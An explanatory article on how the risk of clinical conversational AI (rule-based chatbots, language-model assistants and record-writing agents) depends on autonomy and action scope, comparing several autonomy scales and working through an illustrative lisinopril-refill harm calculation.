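# How the risk of clinical conversational AI depends on its autonomy and on what it may do

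## Three kinds of clinical conversational system and how their errors reach patients

Clinical conversational AI is software that talks with patients or clinicians about a person's health and care. The simplest systems give prewritten answers, while the most capable can open a patient's record, order a test and send a prescription to a pharmacy. All of them make mistakes, but how a mistake reaches a patient, and who has a chance to stop it, depends on the kind of system.

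A rule-based chatbot picks prewritten replies by following fixed rules or a decision tree. A language-model assistant writes its replies with a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text) and takes no action outside the conversation. A clinical agent also runs on a language model, but it works through several steps and uses software tools to read or change clinical systems.

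The boundary between chatbot and assistant is fairly clear. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) distinguishes assistants by their lack of predefined rules and response scenarios, and notes that generated text brings new risks as well as flexibility. Agents are harder to define. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes the task, stops, or hands the case to a human clinician (escalation). *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 223 studies, uses a broader definition. It counts a system as an agent if it has any one of several features, such as calling outside tools or keeping memory between steps, and excludes single-turn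 question answering. By that definition, an assistant that only remembers its working from one step to the next could qualify, though it cannot access a record. Interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) found no agreed meaning of "agentic", so the word on a product's label is a poor guide to what the product can do.

### One request, three systems

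In an invented case, a 71-year-old patient on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, writes to a clinic through its app. The patient reports feeling dizzy on standing up for about a week, says the tablets run out on Friday, and asks for a refill.

The symptom bears on the request because dizziness on standing can mean that the drug is lowering blood pressure too much, in which case sending the usual dose would be a mistake. Dizziness can also come from dehydration, another medicine or an inner-ear problem, and a patient who stops the tablets has untreated high blood pressure again. A clinician would probably want a blood-pressure reading, the full list of medicines and a recent kidney test before deciding. In KevinMD's *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026), a physician argues that medicine consists largely of exploring such exceptions, citing how aging and chronic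 kidney disease interact in their own case.

A rule-based chatbot matches words in the patient's message to its rules. If a patient asks for a refill of tablets and mentions dizziness, the reply depends on which rule fires first. The rule for "refill" gives the number of the refill line and nothing about dizziness. The rule for "dizzy" gives a standard warning to call the clinic, or an ambulance in case of fainting or chest pain, and nothing about the tablets. Either reply would suit some patients, but the script has no branch for the two together, so it will fail in the same way for everyone who types the same words.

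The language-model assistant can connect the dizziness with the refill request. A good reply would explain that the dizziness may be related to the drug, suggest a home blood-pressure reading, and urge the patient to speak to the clinic before Friday. A bad one might, just as confidently, tell the patient to carry on as usual or to skip the tablets until the dizziness passes. The assistant has the kidney test result only if somebody types it into the conversation. It may even lose track of the dizziness if the patient mentions it early and asks for the refill several messages later. Only two of the eight cancer chatbots that Jeong and colleagues reviewed came with any description of how the system remembers the conversation.

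A risky reply can look reasonable. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease who could no longer climb the stairs at train stations. The chatbot recommended giving up smoking, respiratory rehabilitation, various medicines, regular exercise and a visit to a specialist. Experts marked the answer as medically risky because of the exercise, since such a patient should not force movements that bring on breathlessness. Supervised exercise is a normal part of rehabilitation for this disease, so the risk is hard to judge, and a patient is in no position to judge it.

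The clinical agent looks up the prescription, the last blood-pressure reading and the kidney test, then renews the drug, books an appointment or escalates. Suppose it finds a valid prescription and a normal reading from four months ago. The dizziness appears only in the message, and the agent gives more weight to the record, so it renews the old dose and the error reaches the patient as a box of tablets.

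### Reading from the record and writing to it

The record in question is the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Programs usually reach it through FHIR, a standard format that the standards organization HL7 maintains. FHIR breaks the record into typed entries: a blood-pressure reading is an "Observation", a prescription is a "MedicationRequest". A program reads an entry with a GET request and creates one with a POST request. (Changes to an existing entry can go through two further commands, PUT and PATCH.)

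A GET request reads the record without changing it. An agent that fetches the wrong test result may reason badly from it, but nobody else sees the error until the agent says or does something. A POST request adds to the record, where every later reader will see the addition, and it may prompt other people to act. The standard lets each server's operator choose which of these requests to accept for each type of entry, so a hospital can give programs read-only access, or let them create appointments but not prescriptions.

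*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated EHR, where they can retrieve (GET) laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and clinical notes, and submit (POST) medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. For the dizzy patient, an agent would make three or four GET requests and then one POST request, and choosing what to POST is the clinical decision. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a similar test, describes an intended workflow in which a clinician sets a task, the agent plans and sends its requests to the server, and the agent then reports back with a summary, so the clinician reads about a change after the agent has made it.

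An agent can write an order without putting it into effect. Every FHIR prescription carries a status. In HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, "draft" marks a request that is not yet actionable, for instance because it still needs sign-off, while the 2023 release of the list defines "active" as actionable. If the hospital's software accepts only drafts from an agent, the agent can write prescriptions but cannot send them. FHIR's support for writing data is also less mature than its support for reading it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *ASTP Seeks Feedback on Draft Federal FHIR Action Plan*, US officials count a standard way to write outside information into patient records among FHIR's early-stage capabilities.

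### What "risk" means for a medical device

Device regulators use the word in a narrow sense. ISO 14971, the international standard on the subject, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Tartal, in *Risk Basics For Medical Devices*, a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration, works through the standard's terms with a traffic accident. Heavy traffic is the hazard, a potential source of harm. The hazardous situation, in which the hazard actually bears on someone, arises when a distracted driver runs into the car in front. The harm is a large dent. If P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 the probability that it then leads to harm, the probability of harm is

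P = P1 × P2

and severity comes in as a separate quantity.

Software has no moving parts that could injure a patient, so IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from an international forum of device regulators, focuses on the hazards of wrong, unsuitable or late information. In the lisinopril case, the hazard is a wrong belief that the old dose still suits the patient. The hazardous situation is a patient who keeps taking that dose when their blood pressure is already too low, and the harm is a fall. With invented numbers, if one renewal in 500 creates that situation and one such patient in 20 falls and breaks a bone, the probability of harm (P) is 1 in 10,000 per renewal. Severity depends on which bone breaks, and for a 71-year-old a broken hip is much more serious than a broken finger.

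IMDRF also counts indirect harm, including the loss of effectiveness when information is missing or late. A system can therefore hurt this patient by doing nothing. The chatbot that addresses only the dizziness won't send the wrong tablets, but it may leave the patient without any on Saturday.

### Five steps from error to harm

The path from error to harm has five steps: the system errs, someone may catch the error, the output takes effect, someone may reverse it, and the patient is harmed. In the standard's terms, the first four steps largely determine P1 and the last determines P2, though a late reversal can merely shorten the patient's exposure.

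The table shows each party's role in the refill case. It separates the case where a clinician signs each of the clinical agent's orders from the case where the agent carries out a delegated action, which it takes under a standing permission without anyone approving the particular case.

| Step | Rule-based chatbot | Language-model assistant | Agent, clinician signs each order | Agent, delegated action |
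|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system errs | The script's authors left out a case | The model composes advice that is wrong for this patient | The agent proposes the wrong order | The agent chooses the wrong order |
| Someone may catch it | Staff who test the script before launch; afterward the patient | The patient | The clinician who signs | No one, unless an automatic check blocks the order or the agent escalates |
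| The output takes effect | The patient follows the reply | The patient follows the advice | The signed order reaches the pharmacy | The order reaches the pharmacy directly |
| Someone may reverse it | The patient, or a clinician the patient calls | The patient, or a clinician the patient calls | The pharmacist, the clinician or the patient | The pharmacist, the patient, or staff who check the logs |
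| The patient is harmed | Keeps taking an unsuitable dose, or runs out | Keeps taking an unsuitable dose, or stops abruptly | Takes the new tablets and falls | Takes the new tablets and falls |

Only the chatbot's replies can all be checked for errors before any patient sees them, because they are written in advance. The assistant writes each reply after the patient asks a question. The only person who reads that reply is the patient, who asked because they did not know the answer, unless the clinic has the assistant write drafts for a nurse or doctor to read first.

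With delegated action, there may be no second step. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that submits insurance paperwork, where an error enters another organization's system before anyone looks. By this account, the delay between the action and its discovery is the quantity to watch. For the refill, that delay might be an hour if a pharmacist queries the dose, or three months if nobody looks until the next renewal.

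The line between catching an error and reversing it is partly a matter of convention. A pharmacist's check could count as either, but here it counts as reversing because an order takes effect when it reaches the pharmacy. A draft law that Utah officials posted in November 2026 sets the line at the point where the output reaches the patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific person before that point and has authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterward would not count. These checks may still do good, but they belong to the fourth step and help the affected patient only if someone can still undo the error.

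*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that a system's permitted authority should depend on how recoverable its failures are. Recoverability depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on whether its consequences stay within bounds. Liu and Liu had robots and other physical devices in mind, but the same questions apply well to a prescription. The clinic can cancel the order until the pharmacy fills it. After that, someone has to phone the patient. FHIR has a status for orders entered in error, but it only corrects the record and does not retrieve tablets the patient already has. A 30-day supply limits the harm more than a 90-day one. Spoken or written advice reaches the patient without passing through a pharmacy, and the clinic may not know that there is anything to take back.

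### Autonomy and action scope

The risk of a clinical conversational system depends on its autonomy and its action scope. Autonomy is the extent to which the system's output takes effect without a person approving that particular case. Action scope is the set of things the system may do: answer, draft, order, prescribe, or change a record. The two don't have to increase together, although people often speak as if both rise from chatbots to independent agents.

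A chatbot that answers health questions from millions of people, with no clinician reviewing its replies, has very high autonomy but the narrowest possible action scope, since it can only talk. A hospital agent that can prepare any order in the formulary, but needs a doctor to sign each one, has a wide action scope and low autonomy. No professional checks the chatbot's error before it reaches the patient, but the patient must still act on it before it can do harm. The agent's error must get past a doctor, and if it does, it goes out as a real order with the doctor's name on it. Which system does more harm depends on how often each errs, how many errors the doctor or the patient stops, and how bad the remaining ones are.

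The chatbot is autonomous in the sense that matters here, even though the patient decides whether to follow its advice. IMDRF treats output that only helps a user decide as non-autonomous, and a patient can be the user, so the chatbot could be called non-autonomous on that basis. But IMDRF also suggests describing autonomy for clinical users specifically, and that is the sense used here. The relevant approval is case-by-case authorization, in which a responsible person approves one specific action for one specific patient before it takes effect. A patient who reads a reply and decides whether to follow it does not provide that authorization.

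The hospital agent is much closer to current practice than the independent one. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, from February 2026, describes healthcare agents as working under near-total human oversight for safety, regulatory and liability reasons, regardless of how they are marketed.

A single system can also have several degrees of autonomy at once. The refill agent might read test results and book appointments on its own but need a signature for prescriptions. For this reason, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, classify each pairing of a task with an action in its own workflow, rather than the product as a whole. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* likewise warns that giving a robot a single label can hide who approves what.

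A system's autonomy can change while its action scope stays the same. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes such a design in Utah's trial of automated renewals, which covers about 190 medicines, including blood-pressure drugs. Physicians review the first requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, then review a further batch after the renewals have gone out. The system then renews on its own and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. The action is always a renewal, but the physician moves from the second step of the path to the fourth, and then drops out of the path for most patients.

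## Scales for autonomy and for what a system may do

Hospitals, insurers and regulators want a short label for how independent a clinical system is, and researchers and professional bodies have proposed several scales. These scales measure different things, even though their labels look alike and two of them use the same names, A0 to A3. So the same refill agent can fall in the middle of one scale and outside the range of another.

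### Five levels and two boundaries

Liu and Liu propose five levels in their November 2026 viewpoint on delegated clinical action. The examples in the table are invented and follow the lisinopril refill.

| Level | Name | What it might mean for a refill |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Explains what lisinopril does |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Advises the clinician to check blood pressure before renewing |
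| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal, which goes out once a clinician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends renewals by itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure for months, changing doses as readings come in |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a clinician who agrees with the advice still has to open the record, pick the drug and dose, and write the order. At A2, the order already exists and the clinician only has to approve it. The clinician decides in both cases, but writing the order gives them more chances to notice an error. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a doctor who clears forty renewals with one click has arguably not met the requirement.

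The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3, the level at which the system begins to take delegated actions. Suppose a doctor signs a protocol in January that allows renewals for patients with stable blood pressure, and in June the agent renews one patient's tablets under that protocol. The doctor has authorized the policy, but nobody has authorized this renewal individually. Clinicians seem to find a similar line natural. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from handing over parts of a workflow, although the interviewers had not drawn that distinction in their briefing.

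On Liu and Liu's scale, moving from A1 to A2 widens the action scope, because the system can now prepare an order. Moving from A2 to A3 raises the autonomy, because the same order now takes effect without a signature. Because the scale combines action scope and autonomy, it puts the public health chatbot at A0, the lowest level, despite the chatbot's autonomy. This makes sense for a scale meant to govern orders, since a chatbot has nothing to execute, but the label A0 doesn't show whether anyone checks the output.

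Liu and Liu also describe a system by how strongly it influences a decision, how far ahead in time it acts, and how far its scope can adapt, but these features don't set its level. They don't treat the highest level as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Their governance proposals, which include a safety case for each grant of authority, allow a hospital to return an action to a lower level.

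### Why the level belongs to a task and an action

Any single autonomy label is wrong about one of the tasks of a refill agent that books appointments by itself but needs a signature for prescriptions. A hospital told that the agent is "A3" would worry about prescriptions the agent cannot send by itself, and a hospital told that it is "A2" would not know that nobody approves the bookings.

The task alone does not determine the level of autonomy either. An agent renewing a prescription can produce a draft or an active order, depending on what the hospital's server accepts. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, similarly describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not an intrinsic capability of an agent. The same software can therefore be at A2 in one hospital and A3 in another, which is why Liu and Liu assign the level within a particular workflow.

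*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a similar procedure. An institution first splits a workflow into separate tasks, such as summarizing notes or reviewing medicines. It gives each task a starting tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgment. It then considers whether features such as irreversible harm call for closer review. The numbering can confuse readers who know the other scales, because tier 0 here contains the high-stakes tasks that physicians must not delegate.

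Some designs are hard to classify even by pairing task and action. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a tool that acts by itself on some patients' cases and supports a clinician on the rest, according to defined criteria. Such a refill agent might send renewals for patients with a recent normal blood-pressure reading and draft them for everyone else. Liu and Liu's method would rate sending as A3 and drafting as A2. But the dizzy patient from the earlier example has a normal reading on file, so the agent would send that renewal without review. The mistake is in the sorting, and a hospital that classified only sending and drafting would miss it. The hospital would have to list sorting as a separate task.

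### Three other scales

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, built their scale to match tests to a system's role. At L0 a system answers questions that call for an explanation, such as "What is MRI?" At L1 it extracts and combines information, such as the list of medicines in a discharge note. At L2 it advises on a particular patient, and at L3 it plans, uses software tools and queues a draft order for a clinician to sign. The scale stops at L3 because Ye and colleagues leave the independent execution of low-risk, pre-approved steps to future systems. They see a practical reason to go from L2 to L3, since a clinician who has to turn written advice into orders does extra work and may copy something wrongly.

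This scale is called a scale of autonomy, but it mostly measures the scope of a system's actions. From L0 to L2, the levels rise with how much the system contributes to a decision and hardly depend on whether it needs approval. Ranking systems by case-by-case authorization could reverse the order, because a public L0 tool answers patients with no clinician involved, while an L3 agent must wait for a signature every time.

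Xu and colleagues, in their survey of healthcare agents, use two scales side by side. Their autonomy levels run from suggesting (A0), through drafting for sign-off (A1) and acting through "gates" such as policy checks (A2), to autonomous execution (A3). Their risk tiers rank the potential for harm to patients:

- R0: administrative and operational work
- R1: information for patients
- R2: support for clinical decisions
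- R3: direct intervention or time-critical action

The tiers roughly follow how directly a mistake would reach a patient and how much harm it could do. The order is debatable, because information for patients ranks below support for clinicians even though a clinician is far better able than a patient to notice wrong advice.

The two scales are also partly linked. The survey's table of recommended controls pairs A0 and A1 with R0 to R2, A2 with R1 to R3, and A3 with R2 and R3. The table therefore has no place for an agent that books appointments without approval, which is administrative (R0) and autonomous (A3). Elsewhere in the survey, Xu and colleagues give hospital automation a typical level of A2, but the table doesn't pair A2 with administrative work either.

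The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI software for billing. It maintains the CPT codes that US doctors use to report their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sets out which of three terms a code's description should use for AI software. Software is assistive if it provides relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion. It is augmentative if it derives something new, such as a risk score, without interpreting it. It is autonomous if it interprets the data without a physician's involvement at the time. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026), the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way.

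The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgment to carry it out or reject it. At Level II the action will go ahead, but a physician first gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) gave an earlier, looser wording of Level II, in which the software "initiates" options with an alert or a chance to override. That could have covered an alert that arrives after a prescription has gone out.

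Engineers have long used this kind of veto step. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the machine acts once the user approves, and at level 6 it gives the user a set time to object before acting.

### One refill agent on every scale

Three versions of the refill agent might all read the record and conclude that the patient should stay on the same dose, differing only in what happens next.

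| Scale | Drafts the refill for a clinician to sign | Sends it after an hour unless a clinician objects | Sends it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu | A2 | A3 | A3 |
| Ye and colleagues | L3 | Beyond the scale | Beyond the scale |
| Xu and colleagues, autonomy | A1 | A2 or A3 | A2 or A3 |
| Xu and colleagues, risk | R2 | R3 | R3 |
| AMA | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level III |

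Some of these placements are judgment calls. If the agent copied the old prescription into a form without drawing a conclusion about the dose, the AMA's Level I would no longer fit.

The scales differ most clearly in what they count as "autonomous". The AMA's taxonomy classes the drafting agent as autonomous because it reaches a conclusion without a physician, but in Liu and Liu's terms the agent has not crossed the delegation boundary, because it cannot act on that conclusion. The AMA uses the word more loosely outside its billing codes. In June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. A product that only offers recommendations for a physician to accept or reject could satisfy that policy and still count as autonomous (Level I) for billing.

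The label A2 could cause trouble in a contract because two scales define it differently. In Liu and Liu's scale, a clinician approves every order at A2. In Xu and colleagues' survey, an A2 agent may act by itself once its action passes the automatic checks, and needs explicit authorization only for sensitive or high-risk steps. Under that definition, whether a doctor sees a routine prescription refill depends on whether someone has classed such refills as sensitive. A hospital that bought an "A2" agent without naming the scale would not know whether a doctor would see every refill.

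The scales again differ on the version that waits an hour before sending. Liu and Liu do not count silence as explicit authorization, so they group this version with the agent that sends at once. The AMA gives it a level of its own. Both choices are defensible, because a clinician watching the queue could stop a bad renewal, but the delay changes nothing if everyone is busy for that hour.

In the table, the risk tier changes from R2 to R3 when the system sends an order instead of drafting it, although the drug, dose and patient are the same. This is because R3 covers direct intervention, and sending an order is more direct. The risk tier is therefore partly a measure of autonomy, though it looks like a separate scale.

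### Whether one axis is enough

A single scale is easy to remember and works well for comparing versions of one task. Few people would dispute that, for the same refill and the same patients, an agent that sends orders needs stronger safeguards than one that drafts them. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* goes further and assigns a relative risk to each level of autonomy, starting with "minimal" for passive digital tools and "very low" for software that marks up X-rays. Ye and colleagues also draw autonomy and risk rising together along one arrow, and argue that each level inherits the unsolved problems of those below it. An agent that drafts orders can invent facts, as a simple chatbot can, and can also send a malformed request to the record. But counting the ways a system can fail doesn't measure how often a failure gets past the clinician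 who signs, or how much damage it does.

Autonomy levels can be misleading as a ranking of danger when the tasks differ. On Liu and Liu's scale, an agent that books eye appointments by itself is at A3, while one that drafts chemotherapy orders for an oncologist is at A2, even though a mistake in a chemotherapy order could do more harm.

For *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 58,159 public skills on the platform ClawHub in April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 557 about healthcare. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task needs it. A second model then scored each healthcare skill separately for autonomy, from passive tool (L1) to autonomous agent (L5), and for clinical impact, based on whether its output has no bearing on health decisions, informs them, influences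 them or drives them. The table regroups their counts.

| Autonomy | Skills | Influence or drive decisions | Drive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, passive tool | 38 | 2 (5%) | 0 |
| L2, active assistant | 167 | 103 (62%) | 23 (14%) |
| L3, delegated executor | 244 | 130 (53%) | 20 (8%) |
| L4, supervised actor | 107 | 71 (66%) | 12 (11%) |
| L5, autonomous agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Passive tools rarely affect clinical decisions. Among more autonomous skills, the share that is consequential hardly follows autonomy, falling from L2 to L3 and rising again at L4. Most of the skills that drive decisions are at L2 or L3, and 29 of the 107 skills at L4 have no clinical impact. The only L5 skill can call for help and broadcast the user's location in emergencies when the user may be unable to respond. Xu and colleagues conclude that autonomy alone is an incomplete proxy for healthcare risk. They find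 ordinary technical risk ratings incomplete too, because these focus on things like data access and destructive commands, and a skill with harmless permissions can still produce text that sways a patient.

The percentages deserve some caution, partly because a model assigned the labels from what developers had written rather than from what the skills did in use. Five contributors wrote a third of the collection, and the most popular healthcare skill had only 230 installs. Clinical impact here means influence on decisions, not harm. The study's autonomy scale runs from looking up information to acting in the real world, so it partly measures action scope too. Still, the case against a single axis needs only a fair number of skills with little autonomy and large consequences, and others with much autonomy and small consequences. Only a great deal of mislabeling would make both groups disappear.

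*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* makes a similar claim, that risk does not rise steadily with autonomy, and supports it with the example of the agent that submits insurance paperwork. That example is weaker evidence because it shows that autonomous administrative work can be risky, but not that a more autonomous system is ever safer.

Two axes may also be too few. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends four for clinics that use robots: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for the result. Recoverability could be another axis, and Liu and Liu would weigh it even for a system of proven competence. For example, one interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* said that an error rate that is tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct the course, may be unacceptable in an emergency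 room.

Each added axis makes it harder for two people to label a system the same way. Liu and Liu say independent evaluators still need to test how well people agree on their five levels. Autonomy and action scope are worth separating because a hospital sets both when it configures a system. Severity and reversibility depend heavily on the drug and the patient, so they fit better in an estimate of harm than in a label for the system.

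### Where deployed systems sit

Most clinical agents in use today are at or below Liu and Liu's A2. In interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, conducted in the United States between August and December 2025, one participant, a clinical AI researcher, called current systems "0% autonomous" because a physician is always involved. Another participant knew of only one language-model system approved as a medical device in the European Union, a question-answering tool that works under a clinician's direct oversight.

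Participants said that agents were succeeding at writing up consultations, billing, scheduling and requesting insurers' approval. One said that startups choose such work because little of it affects patient safety. Another warned that unchecked errors in a patient's history would, over enough cases, seriously affect lives, so a person usually reviews even the paperwork. The application closest to treatment was an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat some movement disorders. It cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

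The researchers call the gap between this practice and vendors' promises an "autonomy contradiction". Better models alone would not close this gap, because liability is part of the cause. One participant said that a surgeon may distrust a tool because the surgeon is the one "on the hook".

The study's claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings is too broad. The AMA's 2025 taxonomy gives retinal imaging that needs no physician to interpret the image as an example of an autonomous service. Public chatbots also advise patients without a clinician's involvement. The claim is more plausible for language-model agents that place orders or prescribe drugs. The study's sample is also limited, because participants recommended one another and only two of the 20 are listed as clinical end users.

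Published research shows a similar pattern. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the typical level in every field of application is A2 or lower on their scale, and high-risk or irreversible actions consistently still require human approval. Of the 223 studies they reviewed, 103 relied mainly on benchmark datasets, and only six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies with real patients. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) still describes deployments as substantially human-supervised, and in November 2026 Ardic found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Utah's automated renewals are an exception because they meet Liu and Liu's definition of A3 once physicians stop approving them in advance.

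## How expected harm changes with autonomy: a worked calculation

Many people assume that a clinical system becomes more dangerous as it needs less human approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics for agents, makes the general claim that harmful behaviors become more likely as agents gain autonomy. A simple formula helps to show when that is true. It follows the five steps from error to harm:

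H = N × p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × s

- H is the expected harm over all the decisions.
- N is the number of decisions.
- p is the chance that a decision contains a harmful error, meaning one that could hurt the patient if it stands.
- d is the share of those errors that someone or something catches before they take effect.
- r is the share of the remaining errors that someone reverses in time.
- s is the average severity of the errors that are left.

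The formula and the refill figures below are illustrative, and the figures do not come from a real clinic. Many patients who take a wrong dose for a while are not harmed. They count as zeros in s, so s reflects both the chance that an error causes harm and how severe that harm is.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula for automated systems in general. They multiply the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average loss. The second factor corresponds to (1 − d) × (1 − r). In their hypothetical example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month and its software fails on 3% of them. Of these 30 failures, 4.5 cause harm if reviewers catch 85% of them, compared with 25.5 if 85% go through.

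Srivastava and Sah have not tested their formula on data, and they assume that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation. The rate could instead fall as automation increases, because a hospital might test an agent harder before letting it act alone, or it could rise, because the hospital might trust the agent and test it less. They raise the second possibility for Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

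### What autonomy changes and what action scope changes

Autonomy mainly changes d. While a clinician signs each order, d includes every error the clinician notices. Without the signature, d drops to what the automatic checks and the agent's own escalations catch. Autonomy can also lower r, because people may take longer to discover an error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that take several steps without showing the user a failure, and carry the error into later actions. N may also grow because the system no longer has to wait for a clinician.

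Action scope changes s, r and the number of steps. The severity of an error depends on the action, no matter who approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility the same way. In practice, r can depend on mundane details. According to *The Challenges of Electronic Health Records and Diabetes Electronic Prescribing*, pharmacies may not accept electronic cancellation messages because they have to pay for them. Prescribers then have to type the cancellation into a free-text field.

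Mixing up these terms makes autonomy look worse than it is. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, gives the design rule "autonomy raises failure severity" and notes that the rule is qualitative, not a measurement. But the agents it ranks gain permissions along with autonomy, from reading evidence to carrying out changes, so the extra severity could come entirely from the permissions.

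### Ten thousand refills

Suppose a refill agent handles 10,000 requests and makes a harmful error in 2% of them. In one version, a clinician reviews every renewal and catches 60% of the errors. In the other, no one reviews the renewals. In both versions, pharmacists, patients and clinic staff reverse half of the remaining errors in time.

| | Clinician reviews each refill | No review |
|---|---|---|
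| Errors the agent makes | 200 | 200 |
| Caught before taking effect | 120 | 0 |
| Take effect | 80 | 200 |
| Reversed in time | 40 | 100 |
| Harmful errors left | 40 | 100 |

Removing the review makes harm 2.5 times as high. That ratio is 1 / (1 − d), so it depends only on d, the share of errors the reviewers caught. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted patient messages. If the reviewers here caught that share, removing them would raise harm by a third to a half.

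The unreviewed agent's harmful errors would also fall back to 40 if its error rate dropped from 2% to 0.8%, or if the clinic reversed 80% of the agent's errors in time instead of 50%.

Now suppose another agent may also start patients on new drugs. It makes the same number of decisions with the same error rate, but its average error is three times as severe as a bad refill. A clinician reviews all its orders and catches 60% of the errors, leaving 40 harmful ones. These do as much harm as 120 bad refills, compared with 100 from the refill agent, whose orders nobody reviews. The second agent does more harm despite having less autonomy because it is allowed to make riskier decisions.

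### Errors over many steps

The 2% error rate applies to a whole refill, which an agent completes in a series of steps, such as finding the right patient, reading the latest kidney test and filling in the dose. If each step succeeds with probability q and the steps fail independently, a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, a five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time and a 20-step task about 82% of the time. In 10,000 runs of the 20-step task, roughly 1,800 would contain at least one error. Keeping that task's error rate at 2% would require each step to succeed 99.9% of the time.

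This calculation pessimistically assumes that every error spoils the result and that the agent never notices its own mistakes. It may also be too optimistic, because one error can cause others. Revesai and Mushiri (2026), in *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI*, describe agents that invent a clinical fact and then reason correctly from it, so the conclusion looks sound.

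Long tasks can also make review harder. A clinician who signs the final order sees the drug and dose, but may not see that the agent read an old kidney test many steps earlier. So extra steps can both raise p and lower d.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, so H is the same for 200 unrelated errors spread over a year as for 200 errors in one afternoon after a bad software update. The sudden batch, however, may overwhelm the people who normally reverse errors. Rare faults are also hard to measure. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an update causes errors in all 10,000 refills. That adds 100 errors to the yearly average, half as many as the agent's ordinary mistakes, but in most years a hospital that monitors its refills will see none of these errors.

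A fault at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, affected many patients in this way, though no AI was involved. The VA was replacing its EHR one site at a time, and a coding error in the new software sent wrong drug identifiers to a shared database. Hospitals still on the old software used those identifiers to check new prescriptions for interactions and allergies. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), the wrong data went back to October 2020 and staff discovered the fault in March 2023. Testers had confirmed that data reached the database, but not that it was accurate when the old system read it. The fault weakened a check on prescriptions rather than writing bad ones itself, so in the formula it lowered d for thousands of patients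 at once.

A model from another company will catch fewer of an agent's errors if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasting differs greatly from prescribing, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the result is a reason not to multiply two models' miss rates as if they were independent. Hospitals that all buy the best agent could also have the same failures at the same time. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off because the failures coincide.

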